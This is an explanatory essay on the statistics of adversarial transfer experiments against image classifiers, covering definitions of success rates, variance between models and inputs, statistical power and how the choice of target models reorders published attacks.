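# Statistical power and reproducibility in adversarial transfer experiments: what a handful of models can and cannot show

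## What a transfer experiment measures and what it is taken to show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly. In the standard case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly but assigns a different label, often with high confidence, after a change to the pixel values that most people would not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The intention matters because, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), models misclassify adversarial examples much more often than examples with random noise, even when the noise is a much larger change.

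Most experiments on images fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The limit usually applies to each pixel value separately, so on the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 16. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand.

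The most direct attacks use the model's own parameters to work out which small changes to an input will do the most harm. This requires access to those parameters, called white-box access, which someone attacking a commercial service seldom has. That attacker can still train or download a different model for the same task, build adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the service. An example transfers if it also works against the service's model. The source model is the one used to build the example, and the target model is the one that receives it (this is unrelated to the target *label* of a targeted attack).

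Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different numbers of layers, or with different training data, shared many of the same weak spots. They had thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation would be an accident of one training run. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source, the target, the dataset and other factors. An attacker who trains a model on their own data therefore relies partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) puts it. A transfer experiment is meant to estimate how much luck the attacker needs.

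### One experiment, step by step

In an example with invented figures, an experimenter has three image classifiers, A, B and C, and 1,000 labelled photographs. She runs the unaltered photographs through each model, and A misclassifies 50, B 100 and C 120. She then builds an adversarial version of every photograph against A, within a budget of 16, and A misclassifies 800 of them. She passes the same 1,000 altered images, with no further adjustment, to B and C, which misclassify 400 and 150. The counts for the altered images fill the top row of the table below. She repeats the procedure with B as the source, then with C.

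| Source (rows) / target (columns) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%* | 40% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 90%* | 20% |
| C | 25% | 35% | 85%* |
| No attack | 5% | 10% | 12% |

*\* Attack on the source model itself; not transfer.*

The three upper rows form a transfer matrix. The design is crossed because every source is tested against every target on the same photographs. The matrix need not be symmetric, and real ones are not. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five networks against one another and reported the share of adversarial images that the target still classified correctly. With their optimisation-based attack, ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of the images built against GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet correctly classified 11% of those built against ResNet-152. The attack's success rate was therefore 61% from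 GoogLeNet to ResNet-152 and 89% from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet.

The starred diagonal cells hold attacks on the source model itself. They show whether the attack worked at all, but they don't measure transfer, so they don't belong in its average. In the invented matrix, the six off-diagonal cells average 27.5%, while all nine average 46.7%. In a real example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks built on one source, ResNet-50, and averages each attack's results over all thirteen models in the table, including ResNet-50. A simple one-step attack averages 30.3% and its iterated version 27.7%. But the iterated version fools ResNet-50 almost every time, and the one-step attack only about half the time. Over the other twelve models, the one-step attack averages 28.7% and the iterated version 21.7%, so the gap grows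 from under 3 points to 7.

### Three success rates from one set of counts

"Transfer success rate" has more than one definition, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ inputs, $y_i$ its correct label, and $x_i'$ its adversarial version built against source $s$. Let $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ be the labels that the source and the target $t$ give to an input $x$.

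The overall rate counts the target's errors over all adversarial inputs, whether or not they fooled the source:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\#\{i : t(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{N}$$

The conditional rate keeps only the inputs that fooled the source:

$$R_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\#\{i : s(x_i') \neq y_i \text{ and } t(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : s(x_i') \neq y_i\}}$$

The net rise subtracts the errors that the target makes with no attack:

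$$R_{\text{rise}} = R_{\text{all}} - \frac{\#\{i : t(x_i) \neq y_i\}}{N}$$

For a targeted attack, "$= y_i^{*}$", with $y_i^{*}$ the label the attacker wants, replaces "$\neq y_i$" throughout.

The three measures give different results for the invented pair with source A and target B. B misclassified 400 of the 1,000 adversarial images. Of those 400, 360 were among the 800 that had fooled A, and the other 40 had failed on A. The overall rate is 400/1,000, or 40%. The conditional rate is 360/800, or 45%. B misclassified 100 photographs before the attack, so the net rise is 30 percentage points. A paper could report any of the three under the same column heading.

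Wang and colleagues define their success rate over the whole set of adversarial examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines the rate over samples produced to mislead the source. Its formal definition differs slightly because it counts inputs whose label changes on the target, so an input the target already misclassified still counts if it moves to another wrong label. The overall and conditional rates can differ widely unless the attack fools its source nearly every time.

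*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a one-step attack built on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of all inputs, and an iterated attack on 22.8%. On Inception-v3 itself, the one-step attack fooled the model on only 72.3% of inputs and the iterated attack on 100%. If every input that fooled the target had also fooled the source, the one-step attack's conditional rate, counted only over inputs that fooled the source, would be 39%, and its lead would be 16 points instead of 5. Both rates are valid. The overall rate matters to an attacker who can send only one image and cannot check it first, while the conditional rate is more useful for asking whether one model's weakness is shared by another.

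Readers most often lack the error rate on unattacked images. Szegedy and colleagues reported it, and their results show why it matters. Images built against a small network with two hidden layers produced 21.1% errors on a heavily constrained linear classifier and 6.6% on a larger two-layer network. The linear classifier already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the attack did not raise its error rate, whereas the larger network had made no errors on them. Without these baselines, the linear classifier would seem three times as easy to fool. The 2026 benchmark may have a similar problem. One of its targets, a network with adversarial examples in its training data, misclassifies about 40% of the images under weak attacks and under most of the stronger ones, so much of this 40% is probably ordinary error.

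Many experimenters avoid the problem by filtering. Liu and colleagues used only images that all five of their networks classified correctly, reasoning that fooling a model that was already wrong means little, and Dong and colleagues did the same with seven. The unattacked error is then zero, so the overall rate equals the net rise. Filtering has a modest drawback, since the test set now contains only images that every model in the study can classify correctly, and adding another model can change which images qualify.

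### Five claims from one matrix

A population is everything a claim covers, and a sample is the part of it that someone tested. A standard error estimates how far a figure from a random sample typically strays from the population figure. For B's 40% on 1,000 photographs, it is about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For B, it runs from about 37% to 43%.

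Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of low power, in which a system fails once in a billion random trials and a test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a computation. Changing only the training seed produces a second model from the same recipe, with different parameters.

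The interval from 37% to 43% shows how much the result could vary with new photographs if A and B stayed the same, but not how much it could vary with a different B. Whether that matters depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make, and experimenters often use the same matrix to support five different claims.

The narrowest claim is that adversarial examples built against this copy of model A, using this attack and within this budget, often fool this copy of model B. The population is images, so supporting the claim requires only a random sample of images, the error rate without the attack, and a confidence interval. A thousand images are usually enough.

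A broader claim is that the attack works on every model in a list. An experimenter may care about the seven models in the table because they are widely used or were entered in a contest. This claim requires a separate result for each model but no inference to models outside the list. An average is not enough because it can hide a target that the attack rarely succeeds against. For example, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, with Inception-v3 as source, succeeded on 48.8% of images against Inception-v4 and on 7.8% against the most resistant of the three adversarially trained targets.

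Most abstracts make a broader claim, such as that an attack works on convolutional networks, on defended models or on commercial systems. For a claim like this, the population is all models of that kind and the tested models are the sample, so the experiment has to include several of them, chosen in a way that does not favour the answer. Papernot and colleagues did this for one of their two questions. To study transfer within a technique, they split the training data into five separate parts and trained five models with each of five techniques. At least 49% of the examples transferred between any two of their neural networks, and more than 94% between any two logistic regressions. To study transfer across techniques, they trained only one model per technique. They named the decision tree the most vulnerable technique, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on the source, and the deep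 neural network the most resilient, at 1% to 38%, although the cross-technique data contain only one tree and one network.

The broadest version of this claim covers all vulnerable models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) stated the hypothesis that if two models perform a task well and both are vulnerable to adversarial examples, then examples built against one will transfer to the other. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and they built one, a variant of a handwritten-digit dataset on which examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers. A single counterexample would also refute the claim that an attack on language models transfers universally.

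Most papers proposing an attack need to show that it beats another attack. Both attacks must face the same images and targets within the same budget, so that the comparison is within each cell. The advantage must also hold across the models the claim covers, because it can reverse from one target to the next. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two refinements of the momentum attack, EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, score 84.7% and 70.8% on the convolutional network VGG-16. Their ranking reverses on the vision transformer ViT, where they score 25.2% and 31.9%, so whether EMI-FGSM is the better attack depends on which targets are tested. Carlini and colleagues state that no attack is universally strongest.

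The last claim, that some transferable attack exists, needs the least evidence when it is true. Liu and colleagues showed that images built against public networks could mislead Clarifai.com, a commercial service, without knowing its model, training data or label set. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model with 800 queries to each service and made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of inputs and one hosted by Google 88.94%. One well-checked success of this kind establishes the claim for that service, without any sampling of models. Showing that no such attack exists is far harder. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since the defender must show that *no* attack works. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any attack someone actually runs gives only a lower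 bound on the worst case. They add that resistance to one transfer attack may be weak evidence of resistance to others, because success depends heavily on how similar the source and target are.

### The usual design and where it came from

The typical image experiment has one to four source models, from a few to a dozen targets, about a thousand images, and one trained copy of each model. The format goes back to a table in Szegedy and colleagues, which tested six small digit classifiers on adversarial examples made against each of them and included two rows of random noise for comparison. Liu and colleagues used the format on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 images and five downloaded pre-trained networks, three of which were ResNets of different depths. The use of downloaded networks helps explain why experiments usually have only one copy of each model. Training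 a large image network several times is expensive, while a public copy is free and lets other groups attack exactly the same network.

The figure of 1,000 images dates from 2017, when Google Brain ran a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organisers gave entrants 1,000 ImageNet-style images for development and kept 5,000 others secret for the final scoring. The organisers ran every attack against every submitted defence. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks, and others copied the setup in their paper, which used four source models, seven target models (including the four sources), 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16. Entrants in the competition could not know which defences their images would be tested against, but an experimenter who tests on public models picks the targets and can watch the results while developing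 the attack.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) uses nearly the same seven models, with one ResNet replaced by a shallower one, and again 1,000 images. Its table of single-source attacks uses only Inception-v3 as the source. For the momentum attack on Inception-v4, the table gives 44.5%, while the 2017 paper gave 48.8% for nominally the same attack between the same two architectures. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still use 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16 out of 255 in a review of more than a hundred attacks that aims to standardise their evaluation. They test a wider range of targets, with seven other networks, four of which are vision transformers, and five defences. Unless they specify otherwise, the source is one copy of ResNet-50, so the matrix has a single row.

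## Why more test inputs do not make up for few models

Running 5,000 photographs instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error of B's 40% from 1.5 points to 0.7. It would tell the experimenter nothing about a fourth classifier, D. If her claim covers D as well, the argument against relying on more photographs runs as follows:

1. The claim concerns a population of models, such as all convolutional image classifiers.
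2. The attack's success rate differs from one model in that population to another.
3. The experiment includes only a few of those models.
4. More inputs give a more exact rate for each tested model, but say nothing about the untested ones.
5. The uncertainty in the claim therefore depends mainly on the number of models.

The argument does not apply to the narrowest claim, about A and B alone. Extra inputs can also reveal something about untested models. They help to separate real differences between models from noise, which sharpens the estimate of how much models vary. They may also show why examples transfer, which would be a reason to expect transfer to other models. But neither is a measurement of D. Most of the dispute is about how much success varies between models, and whether a handful of downloaded networks can be treated as a sample from any wider population.

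### How much models vary, and how much images do

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) studied source images in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, but their results are also useful for comparing models. They took seven ImageNet classifiers, five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly. They attacked each model on each image with PGD, which takes repeated small steps; CW, which searches for the smallest change that works; and MI-FGSM, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues. This produced 825,005 adversarial examples that transferred.

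The table gives the average share of images that produced an example able to fool the target. For each target, Ozbulak and colleagues used the source whose examples transferred to it best.

| Target | Source | PGD | CW | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ViT-L | 34.2% | 12.5% | 94.2% |
| SqueezeNet | AlexNet | 47.8% | 68.4% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 33.6% | 16.7% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 29.4% | 15.0% | 68.2% |
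| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 27.7% | 13.6% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 67.2% | 26.7% | 84.6% |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 44.7% | 14.6% | 63.6% |

Across the seven targets, the standard deviation is about 14 points for PGD, 20 for CW and 14 for MI-FGSM. Part of this variation comes from the change of source between rows. Removing SqueezeNet alone lowers the CW figure from 20 points to 5, so seven models are too few to establish even how much models vary.

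Success rates don't always vary this much between models. Papernot and colleagues found transfer of more than 94% between any two of their logistic regressions, so those rates differed by less than 6 points, and a few such models may be enough for a useful average. With three targets, 1,000 inputs and success rates near 40%, variation between targets adds more uncertainty than the sampling of inputs once the standard deviation between targets exceeds about 3 points. The standard deviations for all three attacks in the table are far above that.

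Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether the choice of images alone could change a result. They drew 1,000 images, the most common number in the studies they surveyed, at random from the 19,025, recorded the success rates, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. For PGD examples built on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, the success rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across draws. In their abstract, they report this 12.5-point gap as the largest, but their results for PGD on SqueezeNet range from 41.2% to 54.8%, a gap of 13.6 points.

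The gap is the distance between the two most extreme of 10,000 samples. With a true rate near 45%, random samples of 1,000 images have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the extremes of 10,000 samples should lie about 12 points apart. Most of the reported gap is therefore sampling error, though some of the paper's other ranges are wider than this calculation predicts. A single random sample of 1,000 images will usually give a rate within 3 points of the rate for the full set.

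If two papers each draw their own 1,000 images, the transfer rates they measure for the same attack and the same pair of models can easily differ by 4 points. If an attack in one paper leads an attack in another by 3 points, the lead may come from the difference in images.

Choosing images non-randomly does far more damage. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked images by how close a model's second-ranked label came to its first. For PGD examples built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16, the most clear-cut tenth of images transferred 5.4% of the time and the least clear-cut tenth 75.4%. This 70-point gap is larger than any difference between targets in the PGD column. Ordinary noise or a change in contrast, without any attack, also changed the label of about half of the 19,025 images on at least one model. An experimenter who keeps the images that worked in a pilot run will collect many of these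 fragile ones, and adding more images chosen the same way would not correct the result.

### Nouns, verbs and the fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists of language faced a similar problem, with too few words instead of too few models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 to question broad claims about what GPT-4 can do. Experimenter A believes that people perform some task better on nouns than on verbs, and experimenter B believes the opposite. Each randomly picks a set of nouns and a set of verbs and tests a group of participants on them. Suppose A happens to pick easy nouns and hard verbs, while B picks hard nouns and easy verbs. Both can then get a statistically significant result that supports their belief. Adding participants strengthens both results, but they cannot both be true of nouns and verbs in general.

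Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An analysis treats words as a fixed effect if its conclusions are only about the words in the experiment, and as a random effect if those words are a sample from a larger population whose members vary. The two experimenters computed their uncertainty as if the words were fixed but made claims about all nouns and verbs. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that researchers must usually treat language materials as a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. In a transfer experiment, the inputs correspond to the participants and the models to the words.

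This mistake can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and compared several standard tests. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among participants alone, or among words alone, found nonexistent effects at ten or more times the intended rate. But the corrected tests were very conservative when words varied little or participants differed little in their response to the treatment. Similarly, treating models as random can hide a real effect when the models barely differ.

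Other fields have versions of the same rule. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, counts 20 tests of one animal with each of two calls as a sample size of 1, not 20. Testing 40 animals with only two calls supports conclusions about those two recordings, not about the types of call they represent. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most brain-imaging researchers would distrust a comparison between two groups of five highly variable people, but many routinely accept a similar comparison between small sets of pictures.

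### Whether the tested models are a sample at all

The analogy with words has a weak point. A psychologist could draw nouns at random from a dictionary, but no list exists of all convolutional networks, and a claim about them also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. Experimenters use what they can download, which usually means popular architectures that earlier papers used too. (Psychologists often select and match their words by hand as well, and some of them have objected to Clark's correction for this reason.)

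The objection is serious because the usual standard error formula assumes random sampling. Without it, a 95% interval is not guaranteed to contain the population average 95% of the time. The interval may be too narrow if the downloaded models resemble one another more than other models do, or too wide if the experimenter picked models to be as different as possible. The interval also does not account for bias. If every target is a convolutional network and the claim covers image classifiers in general, the average may be wrong by an amount that cannot be estimated from the tested models.

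Work on language models shows the alternatives. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) states that "Models are not random population draws" and reports both per-model and pooled effects. One of these effects is −2.7 points for Qwen3-8B and +2.0 points for Spark X2.6, and both intervals include zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models, treating the model as a fixed effect and the question as a random one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also treats test questions as draws from a much larger set of possible questions, and offers methods for comparing two particular models.

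Treating the tested models as fixed is the right choice for an evaluation whose readers want to know which of the named models is better. In most transfer papers, however, the conclusion is about an attack, and the models are the means of testing it. An experimenter can apply Miller's formulas correctly to a transfer matrix and get error bars that are valid for the tested models but far too small for her claim about the attack.

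Researchers also treat models as random for reasons that have little to do with sampling. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, treats the combinations of model with benchmark and model with language as random because there are hundreds of them and estimating each one separately would give unstable results. A random-effects analysis pulls poorly measured combinations towards the average. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) resamples the languages in its evaluations so that the uncertainty in overall performance includes variation between languages. Its analysis suggests that underestimating variation can make too many differences between models look significant. Neither the languages in a benchmark nor the networks in a transfer experiment are a random sample, but leaving out the variation between languages would amount to assuming that it is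 zero.

An experimenter who accepts the objection can limit the claim to a named list. If the list is the eight moderation services on the market and she tests six of them, chosen at random, the finite population correction cuts the variance of the average to a quarter and halves its standard error. But the list goes out of date when a provider replaces its model.

The objection that the tested models were not a random sample does not justify using the narrow interval for a general claim. If the models do not represent the population, the experimenter has less reason to generalise. She can't reject the wide interval on those grounds and then write that the attack works on convolutional networks. Some general claims from convenience samples are still reasonable, especially when an effect is large and nearly the same in models that differ in most other ways. But these claims assume that untested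 models behave similarly, and adding more images does not test that assumption.

### What each factor adds to the uncertainty

For a crossed design, the contributions can be written down separately. Let an experiment test $s$ sources against $t$ targets on the same $n$ inputs, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average success rate over all the combinations. If the models and inputs are random samples, the variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

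$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{R}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{t} + \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{st} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{stn}$$

The numerators are variance components. $\sigma_S^2$ measures how much sources differ in the strength of the examples built on them, and $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much targets differ in how easily they are fooled. $\sigma_{ST}^2$ measures how far pairs depart from the result expected from their source and target separately, $\sigma_I^2$ measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variation. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) also divide each component by the number of units that average it out, for psychological experiments with two random factors. Only the last two terms contain $n$, so adding inputs cannot reduce the other three.

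The formula leaves out two terms. An image may be unusually effective when built on one source, which adds $\sigma_{SI}^2/(sn)$, or unusually effective against one target, which adds $\sigma_{TI}^2/(tn)$. Both terms shrink as inputs increase, so they matter mostly in experiments with few inputs. There may also be a three-way effect of source, target and input, but one result per combination is not enough to separate it from the residual. For this reason, *DEPART* omits the corresponding term for model, benchmark and language.

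If the average success rate is 40%, a single success-or-failure result has a variance of 40 × 60 = 2,400, in squared percentage points. In an invented case, sources contribute 100 of this, targets 400, pairs 100, inputs 400 and the residual 1,400. With 2 sources, 3 targets and 1,000 inputs, the five terms of the formula are 50, 133, 17, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to about 201, which gives a standard error of 14.2 points. The table shows the effect of changing the design.

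| Sources | Targets | Inputs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10,000 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,000 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,000 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.6 |

Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 lowers the standard error by 0.3 points, while adding three targets lowers it by 3. If half of the residual were due to the omitted effect of target and input, that effect would add only 0.2 to the variance with 1,000 inputs, but about 12 with 20.

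An experimenter who limits her claim to the tested models can drop the first three terms, because she no longer treats those models as a sample. With 1,000 inputs, her standard error then falls from 14.2 points to about 0.8. The data are the same, so the drop comes entirely from narrowing the claim.

The standard error understates the uncertainty when there are very few models. Suppose one source is tested on 3 targets from a population whose success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, similar to the figure for CW above. The standard error of the average is 20/√3, or 11.5 points. With a large sample, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. But the experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 3 targets, and an estimate from so few values is unreliable. The t distribution accounts for this by raising the multiplier to 4.3,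 which makes the interval about ±50 points. An observed average of 45% would then be compatible with almost any population average between 0% and 95%.

If she had used 5,000 inputs and treated them as the only source of uncertainty, she would have reported an uncertainty of about ±1.4 points. She would need about 800 targets to reduce the uncertainty due to targets to that level. More realistic numbers of targets, such as 10 or 30, give ±14 and ±7.5 points respectively.

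The ±50 comes from the t distribution, which assumes that success rates follow a bell curve across targets. This is only roughly true, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the 20-point spread were known exactly from earlier work, the interval would shrink to ±23 points, which is still 16 times as wide as the interval from the inputs.

### The power to tell two attacks apart

Having few models is somewhat less of a problem when comparing two attacks on the same targets. A target that resists everything lowers both success rates, so its resistance cancels out of the difference. Judd and colleagues therefore recommend using the same stimuli in every condition where possible. One attack's lead over the other can still vary from target to target.

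Suppose attack X beats attack Y by an average of 5 points across the population of target models, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If X's lead is normally distributed, X loses to Y on about three targets in ten. A paired t-test at the usual 5% level needs about 34 targets to detect this advantage with 80% power, a frequent benchmark according to a guide from Wharton (2021). With 20 targets, the power is about 56%. With seven, as in Dong and colleagues' table, it is about 20%, so about four in five experiments would miss the advantage.

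The one experiment in five that succeeds would probably be misleading too. If the observed leads vary by 10 points, the average lead over seven targets must exceed about 9 points to reach significance, which is nearly twice the true value. Experiments with low power therefore tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

More images would barely help. With 1,000 images, sampling adds about 2 points of noise to the lead on each target, and less if both attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Removing all of that noise from the 10-point standard deviation would reduce the number of targets needed from 34 to about 32.

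Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that when both participants and stimuli vary in a psychological experiment, adding participants while keeping the same few stimuli raises power only to a ceiling that may be far below 100%. In the usual calculation with one random factor, power approaches 100% as the sample grows. The review by Judd and colleagues gives an example with a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation, and different stimuli in the two conditions. When stimuli account for 30% of the total variance, the ceiling by their formula is about 20% with 8 stimuli and about 70% with 32, even with unlimited participants. They add that many researchers assume enough participants will always ensure adequate power, and cite a meta-analysis in one field where the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli. The imbalance is greater in a transfer experiment with 1,000 images and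 seven target models.

An experimenter can raise the ceiling on power by choosing target models that are more alike, but the results then apply to a narrower population of models. Judd and colleagues give the example of face researchers who edit out facial hair, and whose results may then not hold for faces in general. Similarly, a comparison of attacks on ResNets alone would have more power but would support a claim only about ResNets.

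Extra inputs are sometimes almost as good as extra models. In psychology, *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding participants gives more power than adding repeated trials. But *Power Contours* describes an exception when the effect has the same direction in everyone. In simulations of such cases, power can stay almost constant when researchers trade participants for trials. Similarly, if one attack beat another on every model and only the size of its lead varied, a few targets with many inputs might be enough to establish which was better. The evidence for such consistency is thin in psychology, and for transfer attacks there is direct evidence against it, since the ranking of EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM reverses between VGG-16 and ViT.

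The sign test shows the limit without any assumption about bell curves. It counts the targets on which X beats Y and asks how often a result at least as lopsided would arise if each attack were equally likely to win on any target. If X wins on all $k$ targets, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If an attack wins on all five of five targets, the p-value is 0.0625, which misses the conventional 0.05 threshold no matter how many images were tested on each target or how large the leads were. With six targets, winning on all of them gives 0.031, but a single loss raises the p-value to 0.22. With seven, the p-value is 0.016 for seven wins and 0.125 for six. An attack needs at least nine targets to lose once and still get below 0.05; with nine, the p-value is 0.039.

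A t-test can reach significance with fewer than six targets because it also uses the sizes of the leads, but that is too few values to check whether they follow the normal distribution it assumes. Both tests also treat the targets as independent, and two ResNets of different depths may provide less evidence than two unrelated models.

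## Choosing target models, and how the choice reorders attacks

The choice of target models can change which attack comes out ahead, as it did with EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) objected that most studies measured transfer only between convolutional networks (CNNs), which have similar biases because they all process an image through small sliding filters. They re-tested 12 attacks on a wider range of models and found that several pairs of attacks switched order.

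Their 18 targets were four CNNs, seven vision transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. The vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The spiking networks have units that send discrete pulses. The dynamic networks process a shrunken image first, then crops of the full image if their confidence is still low. The four CNNs and three of the transformers also served as sources.

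The experiment measured the conditional success rate on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven sources classified correctly, using a budget of 16. The 11 targets that were not sources may have misclassified some of these photographs before any attack, so their rates probably include ordinary errors. Those errors matter less when comparing two attacks on the same targets. The design is only partly crossed, because some attacks need features that only certain sources have.

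### Which attacks changed places

A rank reversal occurs when one attack beats another on some models and loses to it on others. Yu and colleagues list four.

| Attacks compared | First attack ahead | First attack behind |
|---|---|---|
| IR against MI and NI | CNN sources; CNN and transformer targets | CNN sources; spiking and dynamic targets |
| LinBP against SGM | ResNet-50 source; CNN and spiking targets | ResNet-50 source; transformer targets |
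| ILA against SGM | DenseNet-121 source; CNN and spiking targets | DenseNet-121 source; transformer and dynamic targets |
| TI against PGD | ResNet-50 source; transformer targets | Transformer sources; transformer targets |

MI is the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, and NI is a variant of it. IR penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, ILA strengthens the perturbation's effect on a chosen inner layer of the source, and TI averages the attack over shifted copies of the image. When computing gradients on the source, LinBP skips the non-linear layers and SGM gives more weight to the shortcuts between layers.

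An experimenter who tested IR and MI only on CNNs and transformers would find IR better on both and have no reason to suspect that MI does better on spiking networks. Each table entry also summarises a group, which can hide exceptions. With ResNet-50 as the source, TI beats PGD on six of the seven transformers but loses on the seventh, Swin-B, by 1.7% to 2.9%.

Reversals are not new, and they also occur on common networks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded that whether a one-step or an iterated attack is better depends on how similar the source and target are. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), the attack CWA beats the attack SVRE on nine transformers, averaging 30.5% to 18.9%, but loses on eight CNNs, averaging 21.3% to 32.4%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP beats VMI-FGSM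 by 17, 19 and 6 points on three CNNs, but loses by 8 and 6 points on the transformers ViT and PiT. On the other two transformers, the two attacks are within half a point of each other. Part of a reversal may come from one attack being better tuned, but that alone would not explain why the winner so often depends on the type of target.

### LinBP against SGM, target by target

Yu and colleagues' detailed results show how much a conclusion can depend on the targets. With ResNet-50 as the source, LinBP and SGM both fool it on almost every image, so the conditional and overall rates are nearly the same. There are 17 targets besides ResNet-50.

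On VGG-16, LinBP succeeds on 91.5% of images and SGM on 85.4%, so LinBP leads by 6.1 points. It leads by 8.3 points on DenseNet-121 and 13.1 on Inception-v3. The table gives LinBP's average lead for each type of target, with a minus sign where SGM is ahead.

| Targets | LinBP wins | Average lead of LinBP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 CNNs | 3 | 9.2 |
| 7 transformers | 0 | −4.9 |
| 4 spiking networks | 4 | 14.2 |
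| 3 dynamic networks | 2 | −0.3 |
| All 17 | 9 | 2.9 |

Tests on only the three CNNs would have shown LinBP winning on every target, by 9.2 points on average. A paired t-test on those three leads gives t = 4.4 and p = 0.048, which is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Those tests would not have shown that LinBP loses on all seven transformers, by 2 to 7 points.

With all 17 targets, LinBP wins 9 to 8, and its average lead is 2.9 points. The leads have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 8.6/√17, or 2.1 points. This gives t = 2.9/2.1, or about 1.4, and a p-value of about 0.19. A 95% interval for the average lead runs from −1.5 to 7.3 points. Two of LinBP's nine wins are leads of less than half a point on dynamic networks, which could easily be due to the choice of photographs.

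Even the 2.9 depends heavily on the mix of targets. Without the four spiking networks, LinBP trails by an average of 0.6 points on the remaining 13 targets, losing on 8 and winning on 5. Spiking networks make up almost a quarter of the 17 targets, but few people would expect them to be a quarter of the image classifiers an attacker is likely to meet. The experiment doesn't establish what their share should be, so the results for each type of target are more informative than the overall average.

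### Three scores for the same images

Yu and colleagues proposed three measures that combine all 18 targets. The first is the share of images that fool a single combined model, formed by averaging the 18 models' output probabilities. The second is the average number of models that an image fools. The third is the share of images that fool all 18.

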